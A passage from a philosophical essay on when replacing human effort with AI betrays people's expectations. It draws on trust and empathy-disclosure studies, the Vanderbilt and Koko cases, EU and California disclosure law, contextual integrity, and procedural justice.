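The professor and the designer disclosed their use of AI, so concealment can't explain why people trusted them less. Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating, and that work seems less legitimate when the effort comes from AI. Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

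In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a professor who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant, according to a summary by the academic Glessmer (2025). Both professors had delegated the grading, so the students were reacting to more than delegation. Glessmer also quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people have even less trust in a person who discloses using AI than in an AI system doing the same task by itself. Doubts about the quality of AI's work would apply equally to both, so the additional loss of trust seems to come from a belief about what the person was supposed to do, which is close to a normative expectation.

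*The transparency dilemma*, the journal article on the experiments, reports that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than disclosure did, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. As in the insurer experiment, people reacted best when they had no reason to think AI was involved, worse when the user admitted using it, and worst when the user had hidden it and someone found out.

But lower trust is not the same as betrayal. An investor may trust a fund less because she expects AI to pick bad investments, without thinking the fund owed her a human. The penalty for disclosure is also not universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites similar penalties for AI in news but both positive and negative effects in advertising. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small study of news readers, only detailed disclosures lowered trust, though readers tended to say they wanted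 the detail.

Among machine-learning experts who read research summaries, disclosure raised trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) suggests two reasons. Many of these readers regarded disclosure as a professional norm, so they saw it as a sign of integrity. And when they didn't know who had written a summary, they got distracted looking for signs of AI, such as the word "delve". Disclosure mostly resolves uncertainty for readers who already suspect AI, and does more damage when people had assumed they were dealing with a human.

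### Empathy with a human or an AI label

People mostly want a good result from grading and advertising, but who sends a message of comfort may matter as much as its content.

An early experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), had participants describe a difficult situation of their own and then read a reply. Some replies came from people and others from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and some were labelled with the wrong source. The AI replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that with accurate labels the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by either.

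*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of labelling replies as human or AI by having AI write all of them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants who were told that a human wrote the reply but suspected that AI had helped also gave lower ratings.

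Participants in the AI group knew from the start that they would hear from an AI, so they were not reacting to concealment. Yet they got less from the same kind of message than the participants who thought they were hearing from a person, even though that second group, if anyone, had grounds to feel deceived. The loss is due to substitution, and disclosure can't prevent it, because knowing that no human wrote the message causes it.

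Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies as a class project with a newer model. Among the 272 people in the analysis, the human label again raised ratings of empathy, by 0.47 standard deviations compared with 0.34 in the original. The label clearly affected whether people felt that the writer shared their feelings and cared, but not whether they felt understood. Zhao did not find the penalty for suspected AI help, perhaps because the sample was too small.

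The other study found a much weaker effect of labelling. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for someone whose relationship was in trouble. Whatever the label, participants thought the AI's advice was better and showed more understanding. In the first experiment (641 participants), the label had no significant effect. In the second (500 participants), which used more prominent labels, advice labelled as AI scored lower on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and on sharing the person's emotions (3.08 against 3.41). The label did not significantly change ratings of how well the writer understood the person or how much the writer wanted to help.

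The participants in this study judged advice meant for someone else. Rubin's and Zhao's participants had just confided an experience of their own and were waiting for an answer, a position much closer to a bereaved friend's. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in acute need of empathy might react differently. The researchers also chose texts that earlier readers had found especially human, which may have weakened the effect of the label.

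The main finding of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* is that people tend to choose a human when they can. Some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait much longer for a human reply.

None of these experiments measured betrayal. The participants had no claim on a stranger's sympathy, and they had fairly little to lose. If a friend who owes you his attention has AI write to you instead, he takes away something similar that you were entitled to.

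### Vanderbilt and Koko

Many readers of the Vanderbilt email about the Michigan State shooting presumably thought its signatories had written it until they reached the small print about ChatGPT. In her apology the next day, associate dean Nicole Joseph stood by the email's message of inclusivity but regretted using ChatGPT to speak for the community "in a time of sorrow" (Perrotta, 2023, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*). BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* reports that two associate deans stepped back from their duties while the university reviewed what had happened.

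A more prominent notice would not have resolved the objection of the student quoted by HuffPost, who complained that the senders couldn't "be bothered to reflect on it". The student objected to AI replacing the senders' own reflection, and a clearer notice would only have made that easier to see. A defender of disclosure can argue that small print at the bottom of an email barely counts, and a notice at the top would have spared readers the unpleasant surprise. But Joseph's apology, too, was for the use of ChatGPT, not for the size of the print.

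Koko is a nonprofit whose users send one another short messages of emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had tried using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply instead of writing their own. Morris reported that people rated these messages higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy feels empty.

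Many readers thought Morris meant that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them, and they were furious. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it. The public was angry mostly about concealment and consent, while Morris stopped because of concerns about AI substituting for people. If his reply was accurate, the messages lost their value even though Koko had been open about them.

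Neither case is strong evidence about how most recipients felt. Newspapers quote the people who complain, and Morris gave his impression of what went wrong without figures to support it. But both fit the experiments on empathy, in which people who knew about the AI still valued the message less.

### What the mourners are deceived about

Sahebi and Montefiore analyse undisclosed AI using the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between three kinds of robot deception. *External state* deception is about the outside world, such as telling someone you saw a horse in the street when you didn't. The other two kinds are about the deceiver's own mind or abilities. In *superficial state* deception you pretend to have a feeling or ability you lack, and in *hidden state* deception you pretend to lack one you have, for instance by acting as if you don't understand a language so that you can eavesdrop.

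Sahebi and Montefiore point out that someone who delivers an AI-written eulogy may truly have loved the dead woman and wished her well. The mourners falsely believe that the speech demonstrates that love, but their mistake is about where the speech came from rather than what the speaker feels. The tidied meeting notes mislead in the same way. Your colleague may be right that you can write clear notes, but is wrong to think that you did so this time.

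On this analysis, the eulogy and the notes differ mainly in how much the false belief matters. Hardly anyone cares who tidied the notes or whether a writer used a spell-checker, except in a spelling bee. Mourners at a funeral care a great deal that the words come from the friend. Sahebi and Montefiore conclude that people should disclose nontrivial use of AI.

Disclosing the use of AI solves only part of the problem. Suppose the friend begins by announcing that ChatGPT wrote the eulogy. Nobody is deceived, but the mourners still don't get what they came to hear. The speech was supposed to be evidence of her affection, and it was good evidence partly because writing it would have taken her time and thought. Having AI write it removes that evidence, whether or not she admits it. Hiding the AI is worse because it also gives the mourners false evidence.

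Sahebi and Montefiore also imagine a friend so overcome by grief that she could not have finished a eulogy in time without AI, and who endorses every word. They think it may be permissible for her not to mention the AI at all. If she did tell the mourners that she used it because she couldn't find the words, few would be likely to feel betrayed, since her reason would itself be evidence of what she felt. Disclosure would only confirm the insult if she had used AI because she couldn't be bothered to write the eulogy herself.

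### Are disclosure and consent enough?

The main alternative to the anticipated-betrayal test is the view that deployers may automate any task if they tell the affected person and she agrees. This leaves the decision to her, so the deployer need not guess how she would feel. It also works when two patients disagree about the same scan, because the clinic treats them alike by giving both the choice. And it explains why some substitution is harmless, since someone who agrees to it has released the deployer from any commitment to use a human.

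For the mammogram, this may well be all that ethics requires. The patient wants an accurate reading, the clinic can explain how accurate the AI is, and she can ask for a second radiologist if the clinic offers one. The view is less convincing in other cases.

People often don't take in what a notice tells them. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues reminded participants three times that the advice they were reading came from a human, came from an AI, or had an unspecified author. At the end, 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions. They were paid to take part, and the task took a median of nine minutes. Patients who sign a stack of forms before an appointment have less reason to pay attention. When Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon, only 103 of 616 participants failed the check. Deployers can therefore inform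 people much better than small print does, but a duty to disclose still lets a deployer that would rather people didn't notice comply and keep most of the benefits of concealment.

Consent also means little without an acceptable alternative. A customer who needs insurance will sign whatever the notice says if every insurer uses AI to decide claims, or if her employer chose the policy. Disclosure prevents a lie and might allow regulators and journalists to examine the system, but it does not show that she has accepted a machine's decision in place of a person's. Some laws try to provide an alternative by giving people a right to human review, a topic that belongs under the fairness of decisions.

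If the sender of the condolence message adds "written with AI", the bereaved man has accurate information but still lacks his friend's attention. Asking his permission beforehand would be even stranger, since he would have to excuse his friend from thinking about him while he is grieving.

A supporter of disclosure can reply that an openly AI-written condolence message may be disappointing but can't be a betrayal, because the friend who sent it never pretended to offer more. That depends on what the friend owed. If friendship includes a commitment to give some thought to a friend who has just lost someone, admitting that you gave none doesn't fulfil it. The reply does work for acquaintances, who owe each other little more than a card.

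Finally, if Schilke and Reimann are right, a designer who admits to using AI is certain to lose some of her clients' trust, while one who keeps quiet loses more, but only if someone finds out. When detection is unlikely, hiding the AI can therefore be in the designer's interest. Schilke and Reimann discuss leaving disclosure voluntary, making it mandatory and enforcing it with tools such as AI detectors, or building workplaces where using AI is normal and accepted. Enforcement with a detector would be only as fair as the detector is accurate. Making AI use normal might reduce the loss of trust by changing what people expect, but that may not mean they are treated better.

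### Legal duties to disclose AI

European law now requires some disclosure, though much less than is demanded by the view that disclosure and consent are enough. The main rules, in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but kept Article 50's general starting date (see the law firm Goodwin's note *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The only exception was for providers of generative systems already on the market, who had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated.

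The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out separate duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, with an exception for standard editing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and must inform people when using systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

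These duties don't cover most of the cases that a deployer would use the anticipated-betrayal test to decide. The man who sends an AI-written condolence message is using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose, which the Act excludes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI covers only systems that communicate with them directly. It doesn't cover background systems, such as one that calculates an insurance payment or reads a scan, or a chatbot whose words are passed on by a human. A patient who types questions to a clinic's chatbot must therefore be able to tell that it is AI, but this duty doesn't apply if her doctor copies the chatbot's answer into an email. Other rules might still require the insurer or the clinic to disclose the use of AI, because Article 50 doesn't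 override other transparency duties in European and national law.

An email like Vanderbilt's would probably also be exempt, even if it counted as text published to inform the public, because the staff who signed it could say they had reviewed the wording and took responsibility for it. An exception for human-reviewed text is sensible if the danger is that AI will spread false information, but it doesn't help a reader who minds that nobody reflected on the tragedy.

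California's Assembly Bill 3030, a law on medical messages, makes a similar exception. Since January 2025, it has required clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a notice that AI wrote the message and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a doctor can send a patient a chatbot's words as her own.

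## Contextual integrity and the purposes of a social setting

A doctor who signs text written by a chatbot may comply with California law and still fail her patient. Whether she does depends on what doctors owe patients, and a deployer applying the warrant version of the anticipated-betrayal test needs a way to work that out besides imagining who would be upset. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2019), describes such a method for privacy. Her theory, contextual integrity, began as an attempt to understand what people thought new information technologies were threatening. Nissenbaum (2007) complained that many philosophical theories of privacy gave little help with real conflicts, because the disputed practices usually had benefits too. The result was "a free-for-all of preferences". A deployer who only predicts how people will feel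 has much the same problem.

### Norms, flows and purposes

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A patient loses no privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but a friend who tells others about your troubled marriage violates your privacy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the social setting, or *context*, such as health care, education or friendship.

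Each setting has its own roles, typical activities, norms and purposes. Its norms may be unwritten, approximate or familiar only to locals. Nissenbaum thinks she once gave too little weight to purposes, which she now regards as the essence of a setting. Health care, for example, exists to relieve pain, prevent contagion and cure disease, although people disagree about which matters most.

To check whether a practice fits the norms, an analyst describes the information flow with five parameters: the *subject* (the person the information is about), the *sender*, the *recipient*, the *information type* and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information passes). *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* gives the example of a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's health. The patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender, the stranger is the recipient, the information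 type is health information, and the doctor breaks the transmission principle of confidentiality.

Checking each parameter can reveal changes that are otherwise easy to miss. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because you can see a passer-by who is looking at you but not the person behind a camera. She is replying to defenders of the cameras, who argue that any passer-by could see the same things. Consent is only one of many transmission principles, which also include "in confidence" and "required by law". Her theory therefore differs from the view that any practice is acceptable if people know about it and can refuse.

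If a flow departs from the entrenched norms, there is a *prima facie* violation of contextual integrity, meaning that the practice is presumptively wrong but further argument may vindicate it. The analyst then compares the old and new practices in three respects:

1. the interests of those affected, including who gains and who loses;
2. ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech;
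3. the purposes and values of the setting itself.

Debates about privacy often overlook the purposes of the social setting. Patients have an interest in keeping their medical records from employers, and employers have an interest in seeing them. Weighing these interests against each other may not settle who should have access. But patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore also serves the purpose of health care. The same reasoning can favor disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

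Nissenbaum favours entrenched norms by default because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She allows exceptions because a new flow of information may be highly beneficial.

### Where the information goes and who does the work

Automation often sends personal information somewhere new, and contextual integrity applies to those cases without modification. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a condolence message to a friend may type in what the friend told him about his wife's last weeks. The company that runs the chatbot then has details the friend shared in confidence. The friend could feel betrayed by that even if the sender discarded the draft and wrote the message himself.

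In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2024) discusses mental health chatbots whose makers share users' data widely, including for targeted marketing. The companies promise something comparable to therapy, so users expect the confidentiality of therapy. AI can also draw sensitive conclusions from data that looks harmless. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think enthusiasts exaggerate this ability, but agree that rules can't rely on the type of data alone. They recommend also considering who shares the data and what it is for.

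A deployer can separate objections to where information goes from objections to who does the work by imagining that the AI runs entirely on the deployer's own computers and sends nothing out. That should satisfy a patient who worried about where her scan was going. The bereaved friend's secrets would also be safe, but he still wouldn't have a message that his friend had written.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity has to be extended to cover who performs a task, because none of its five parameters specifies who does the work. She now thinks a sixth may be necessary, for how the recipient uses the information, but that too is about information. The extension needs norms about who performs a task, such as "students sit their own exams".

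There are good reasons to think such norms exist. Nissenbaum treats norms about information as one of the many kinds that govern behaviour in a setting. Mussgnug argues that a setting's integrity also depends on its best practices, established procedures and standards of excellence. Elizabeth O'Neill's *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022) extends the theory to the full range of human concerns. O'Neill defines a setting's integrity as the extent to which its practices and norms advance the shared ends of its participants.

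It is harder to show that a particular task has a norm about who performs it, since the fact that people have always done it proves little if nothing else could. How a setting treats *human* stand-ins is better evidence. Politicians openly employ speechwriters, but a student who pays someone to sit his exam is cheating. If a setting already forbids human stand-ins, using an AI stand-in breaches an existing norm. If any qualified person may do the task, it may be unclear whether the norm excludes AI or people formed it without AI in mind.

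The current version of the method, in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, allows for that uncertainty by distinguishing a breach from a *lacuna*, a case that no existing norm covers. Both require the full evaluation, but in a lacuna the analyst has no entrenched norm to presume in favour of, so the evaluation starts out less weighted against automation.

### A teacher's reference letter

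Suppose a teacher has forty university references to write. She pastes each student's marks and her own notes into a public chatbot, has it draft the letter, and signs the result. Her notes on one student, Maya, mention that she had a bad term because her mother was ill. The setting is education, or more narrowly university admissions, and the main roles are student, teacher and admissions officer. A reference is supposed to give the university a first-hand judgment that it can't get from marks, and to give the student a fair hearing.

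The theory applies directly to the notes, because drafting with a chatbot adds a flow of information that the usual letter doesn't involve.

| Parameter | The usual letter | Pasting the notes into a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Sender | Her teacher | Her teacher |
| Recipient | The admissions office | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Information type | Marks, conduct, her mother's illness | The same |
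| Transmission principle | In confidence, at Maya's request | Under the company's terms of service |

The recipient and the transmission principle have changed, so there is a presumptive violation. Maya's mother is also a subject of the information, and nobody asked her either. In the evaluation, the teacher's interest in saving time competes with the family's interest in privacy. Autonomy counts against the practice, because Maya needs the reference and can hardly object. The purpose of the setting also counts against it, because students who learn that their confidences go to a company will confide less, which will make their references less informative. The teacher can easily avoid these problems by adding the illness to the letter herself or by using a system that the school controls.

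The extended theory covers who writes the letter. A secretary may type a reference and a colleague may correct its grammar, but a colleague who never taught Maya may not make up an opinion of her for the teacher to sign. The existing norm therefore seems to be that the judgment must come from someone who knows the student. Whether the teacher breaches it depends on what she gives the chatbot. She might supply a page of observations, for instance that Maya repeated a failed experiment three times until she found the fault, and have the chatbot arrange them. But if she supplies only the marks and asks for something enthusiastic, the chatbot will invent the judgment.

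Invented praise saves the teacher time and may help Maya, but it deceives the university and hurts applicants whose teachers were honest. Fairness is also a reason to allow some use of AI, because it could help students whose teachers know them well but write badly. The purpose of a reference, which is to give the university information it can't get from the marks, decides which uses are acceptable. An invented letter adds no such information, but the university can learn as much from a letter in which AI arranged the teacher's own observations as from one she wrote unaided.

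A traditionalist could reply that a long, careful letter also showed that the teacher thought Maya was worth an evening's work. AI removes that evidence even if the letter's observations are genuine. But the evidence was always weak, because a teacher with forty letters to write has less time for each one than a teacher with five, whatever she thinks of the students. The norm worth keeping is that the teacher must supply the judgment, even if she doesn't write every sentence.

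The prediction version of the anticipated-betrayal test would give a different result if the teacher considered only Maya. Maya might be delighted with the invented praise, but the admissions officer would have grounds to feel betrayed. An analyst who starts from the setting has to consider every role in it. Maya might also feel betrayed if she learned that a chatbot had arranged her teacher's observations. Her feeling would be understandable but probably not warranted, because a reference can serve its purpose almost as well without the teacher choosing each word.

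### The scan and the condolence message

If AI finds disease in scans at least as reliably as a qualified person, the norm that a person must read them loses most of its justification, and a patient who feels betrayed only because AI replaced that person has no warranted complaint. Her complaint could be warranted if the person who read her scans also explained them to her.

The verdict also does not cover every diagnosis. Mussgnug describes how psychiatrists rule out one condition after another while considering a patient's culture and how a label might affect her. He argues that AI based on statistical correlation lacks the situational awareness this requires. But his argument concerns ability, so it would no longer hold if an AI system turned out to do this well.

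Using AI to write a condolence message to a friend breaks the same norm that already ruled out having a hired secretary write it. It also defeats the purpose of consoling the friend. The only consideration in its favor is the sender's convenience, so the presumption that it violates contextual integrity stands.

The two norms also deserve different amounts of initial deference. O'Neill's rule of thumb is to be more cautious about changing old norms, and less cautious where we understand well what a norm is for. Having a second person read every mammogram is a modern practice, and we know it is meant to catch what the first reader misses. Consoling friends is far older, and few people could fully explain what makes it work.

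Contextual integrity thus supplies some of the content that the warrant version of the test lacked. A deployer can ask whether the expectation it would violate served the purpose of the setting. The railway commuter's expectation of a human announcer did not, because the purpose of announcements is to help passengers catch trains. Purposes also help to identify the unspoken commitments that come with a role, but they do not account for every warranted feeling, because an explicit promise, such as the clinic's promise of two radiologists, binds the deployer whether or not it serves any wider purpose.

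### Facts or standards

Nissenbaum writes that the norms of a setting "describe, prescribe, proscribe, and establish expectations". But describing differs from prescribing, just as a patient's prediction about who will read her scan differs from her view of who should read it.

If the norms in contextual integrity only describe what people do, the theory seems to turn habits into duties. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, recalls the legal scholar Lisa Austin's 2003 objection that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory that takes existing norms as its benchmark can't explain what is wrong with that surveillance. If the norms instead prescribe what people should do, we need a reason to obey them, and the fact that people generally do is not enough.

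Nissenbaum's two stages are a reasonable answer. The first describes what people expect, and the second assesses whether those expectations deserve protection. She accepts that a theory that always favored entrenched norms would be merely descriptive. But this answer works only if people carry out the second stage.

*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine works that used contextual integrity to assess privacy in language models. Seven specified all five of the framework's parameters, but all nine relied on some substitute for the setting's norms, mostly legislation or people's stated preferences, and none carried out the evaluation that the framework calls for. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing someone on a train can be legal and still violate their privacy. Preferences are no better as a substitute, because patients may dislike a law that makes doctors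 report certain diseases even though the reports serve the purposes of health care.

A deployer could easily make the same mistakes with the anticipated-betrayal test. If 70% of a hospital's patients said they would feel betrayed by an AI reader, the hospital would have good evidence for the prediction version of the test but still wouldn't know what it owed them. It wouldn't learn that by complying with the AI Act's disclosure duties either.

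Surveys are still useful, because unwritten norms exist only in what people think and do. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments as evidence that people's privacy expectations are sensitive to all five parameters, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point. A hospital could learn more by asking patients what they think it owes them, and why, than by asking only how they would feel. To settle on the norms themselves, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest discussion among groups such as researchers, government representatives and industry professionals, and a hospital would have to include patients as well.

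### Which comparison and which norm

Prégent's own objections are about how an analyst chooses the norms. One is the problem of *invalid comparison*. In earlier work, Nissenbaum compared searching the web with using a library, and argued that search companies should keep search histories strictly confidential, as librarians do with borrowing records. Prégent points out that newspapers and television are also public sources of information, and that starting from them would have led to a much more lenient result. She also thinks the comparison undermines the theory, because norms are supposed to get their authority from the particular setting that shaped them.

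The condolence message has the same problem. An AI-written message is a poor substitute for a handwritten letter, but it looks entirely normal next to a printed card, which also contains a stranger's words.

Nissenbaum has since conceded that many new practices have no good precedent, and says an analyst can evaluate them without one. That helps only if the analyst admits there is no precedent. Prégent warns that someone who picks a lenient comparison will find no departure from the norms and never reach the evaluation. This is a real weakness, because in the current version of the method the analysis ends once a practice conforms. The obvious remedy is to consider purposes whenever the comparison comes from a different setting. In the case of the card, that would reveal the difference. Nobody thinks the sender composed the printed verse, and the recipient is consoled because someone chose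 it, signed it and perhaps added a line.

Prégent's other objection, the problem of the *prevailing norm*, is that several norms may compete even within a single setting. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA Patriot Act opened library records to the government, contrary to the librarians' code. Whether an analyst treats the Act or the code as the library's norm will depend on her politics.

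Both problems are worse for what Prégent calls socially disruptive technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. These change the norms and values of a setting so deeply that for a while there is nothing settled to judge them by. She concludes that contextual integrity can assess them only in retrospect. (Whether practices that survive then become the new norms is a question about how expectations change.)

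Prégent admits she has no clear threshold for when a technology counts as disruptive in this sense. AI may well qualify in some settings and not in others. Chatbots have changed how people write to the bereaved much more than they have changed what the bereaved need, and AI has not changed the purpose of a mammogram. The case of education is less clear, because people disagree about what students should still learn to do for themselves. The extended theory is therefore most reliable where AI changes how people pursue a purpose but not the purpose itself.

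The sociologist James Rule doubts that analysts would agree even about settled purposes. According to Prégent, he thinks a setting's values are rarely as easy to identify as Nissenbaum assumes. Nissenbaum lists curing illness and relieving suffering among the values of American health care. But much of American health care runs as a market, so one could argue that its dominant values are efficiency and getting drugs on sale quickly.

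In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that if courts adopted the theory, its vagueness would favour companies that can afford to argue every point, case after case. An insurer could use the same vagueness outside court. It could describe the purpose of insurance as keeping premiums low, and automated refusals would then serve that purpose.

Rule is probably right that careful people will sometimes disagree. Still, a claimant can use an insurer's own advertising to dispute its account of what insurance is for, but she can hardly dispute its private forecast of her feelings. Some cases also involve hardly any disagreement. Nobody believes, for example, that condolences exist to save time. Diamantis's concern is harder to answer, and it is a reason not to let the deployer alone define the purpose.

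### Norms that were already unjust

Suppose an insurer's human reviewers have always been quicker to refuse claims from poor neighbourhoods, and the insurer trains an AI system on their decisions. The system refuses the same people. It breaks no entrenched norm, and the claimants may be too used to such treatment to feel betrayed.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel raises this kind of problem in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), a reply to O'Neill. If technology reinforces an injustice without violating any norm, nothing triggers the evaluation. He adds that a norm may have lasted because it serves the powerful rather than everyone. Nissenbaum had acknowledged a similar criticism, and hoped her evaluation was as likely as any to expose "the tyranny of convention".

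O'Neill replies that in her version, an analyst looks beyond norms to how a technology affects people's ends, and in the last step can appeal to ethical principles that the society doesn't accept. A setting also has little integrity if its norms serve its members' shared ends badly. The insurer's system would fail on these grounds, but the principle it violates, that insurers should treat like claims alike, comes from outside the existing practice. Van de Poel's objection therefore shows that a deployer can't treat the absence of a norm violation as permission to automate, just as it can't treat the absence of anticipated betrayal that way.

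Van de Poel also points out that some technologies blur the boundaries between settings, as social media do with friendship, work and public debate, so that people no longer know which norms apply. The Vanderbilt email was ambiguous in a similar way, though new technology didn't cause the ambiguity. It could be read as an administrative notice, which officials often leave to others to draft, but many readers took it as an expression of sympathy, which officials don't often delegate.

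### Appropriateness as convention

Nissenbaum presumes that entrenched norms contain some wisdom. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a less flattering account of their origin. It defines a *convention* as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a *sanction* as anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour becomes a *norm* when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared widely among strangers, encourages it. People learn from experience what fits a situation and then mostly act on it automatically. They often can't state the rule they are following, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

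On this account, an outburst from someone who feels betrayed is itself a sanction. It is good evidence that a norm exists, but many norms are arbitrary, so it is poor evidence that the norm is worth having. The strength of the feeling doesn't show this either. Leibo and colleagues argue that people react just as strongly when someone violates a peculiarity of their own culture as when someone violates a principle that most cultures share. A bereaved man whose family always writes condolences by hand might be as offended by a typed letter as by one written without any thought. We can explain why the thoughtless letter is worse only by considering the purpose of condolence.

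Leibo and colleagues also distinguish between strangers, whose dealings follow general norms, and friends, who develop their own conventions, such as taking turns to pay for dinner. Two friends who have exchanged AI-written verses for years might find another one consoling, even at a funeral. General norms of friendship therefore can't settle every case, and a sender who knows the recipient well can judge better from that knowledge than from any general norm. A clinic can't know thousands of patients that well, and a single clinic can't change what patients in general regard as appropriate merely by acting differently.

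Leibo and colleagues' account is less compatible with O'Neill's reliance on shared ends. They think societies hold together despite deep disagreements about values because norms and institutions keep conflicts under control. If that is true of insurance, analysis will not uncover a purpose that insurers and claimants share, so they will need a fair way to settle what a reviewer has to do.

Leibo and colleagues also say explicitly that appropriate behaviour may be morally bad. They cite research by Babcock and colleagues showing that unrewarding tasks at work fall disproportionately on women, who volunteer and are asked more often. Suppose an office has always left it to one woman to write the condolence cards, and she starts using AI for them. Her colleagues may well feel let down. A bereaved colleague can fairly expect some thought from the people he works with, but the convention that she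 must do all of that thinking for them was never fair to her.

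## Procedural justice and decisions made about people

Even when insurers and claimants disagree about what insurance is for, they can often agree that some ways of deciding a claim are unfair. *Procedural justice* is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Psychological research on it since the 1970s suggests another explanation of why people object when AI makes decisions about them. Perhaps they mind that nobody asked for their side or told them why they lost, and would mind just as much if a person had treated them that way. If so, a deployer could meet the objection by improving the procedure, without handing the task back to a human.

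### Why people care about procedure

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker set out the first major theory in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker will consider. A judge controls the decision but may let the parties control much of the process. People in simulated trials generally preferred adversarial procedures, in which each side presents its own case, to inquisitorial ones, in which the court investigates. They tended to think the adversarial procedure fairer even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that this was mainly because presenting your own evidence gives you some influence over the result.

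On that explanation, a claimant might object to an automated refusal because she had no chance to mention a symptom missing from her file. A text box would help, provided the program took account of what she typed.

Gerald Leventhal (1980) thought that people judge procedures by six rules, whose importance varies with the situation:

1. *consistency*: the procedure treats people alike and stays the same over time;
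2. *bias suppression*: the decision-maker has no personal stake and no fixed preconceptions;
3. *accuracy*: the decision rests on good information;
4. *correctability*: people can appeal and get mistakes put right;
5. *representativeness*: the procedure takes account of the concerns of those it affects;
6. *ethicality*: it respects basic moral standards, such as those against deception.

Software can follow some of these rules well, partly because it doesn't get tired. But a claims program does worse on bias suppression if the insurer has tuned it to save money. None of the six rules explicitly requires a human decision-maker, so anyone who thinks fairness requires one has to derive this from the ethicality rule or add a seventh rule.

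Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also want to be heard for reasons other than influencing the decision. We take the way an authority treats us as a sign of our standing in the group. An official who listens politely shows us that we are full members whose views count. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the target was decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

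This effect depends on people feeling that someone heard them, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They cite a study in which speaking up made a procedure seem less fair to people who thought their words would have little influence.

Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded from a 1996 research review that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. A claimant whose insurer pays promptly has little reason to ask how it decided. If an insurer surveys all its customers about automated decisions, it will hear mostly from people who have never had a claim refused, so it may badly underestimate how the others would react.

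### Early studies of algorithmic decisions

In 2018, Min Kyung Lee had people read about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, which they saw as requiring human skills.

The same year, Reuben Binns and colleagues published three experiments on different styles of explaining algorithmic decisions. The style mattered mainly to participants who could compare several. Some participants objected that the decisions were arbitrary or generalised from other people, and others found them undignified. The paper's title, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, comes from one of the complaints.

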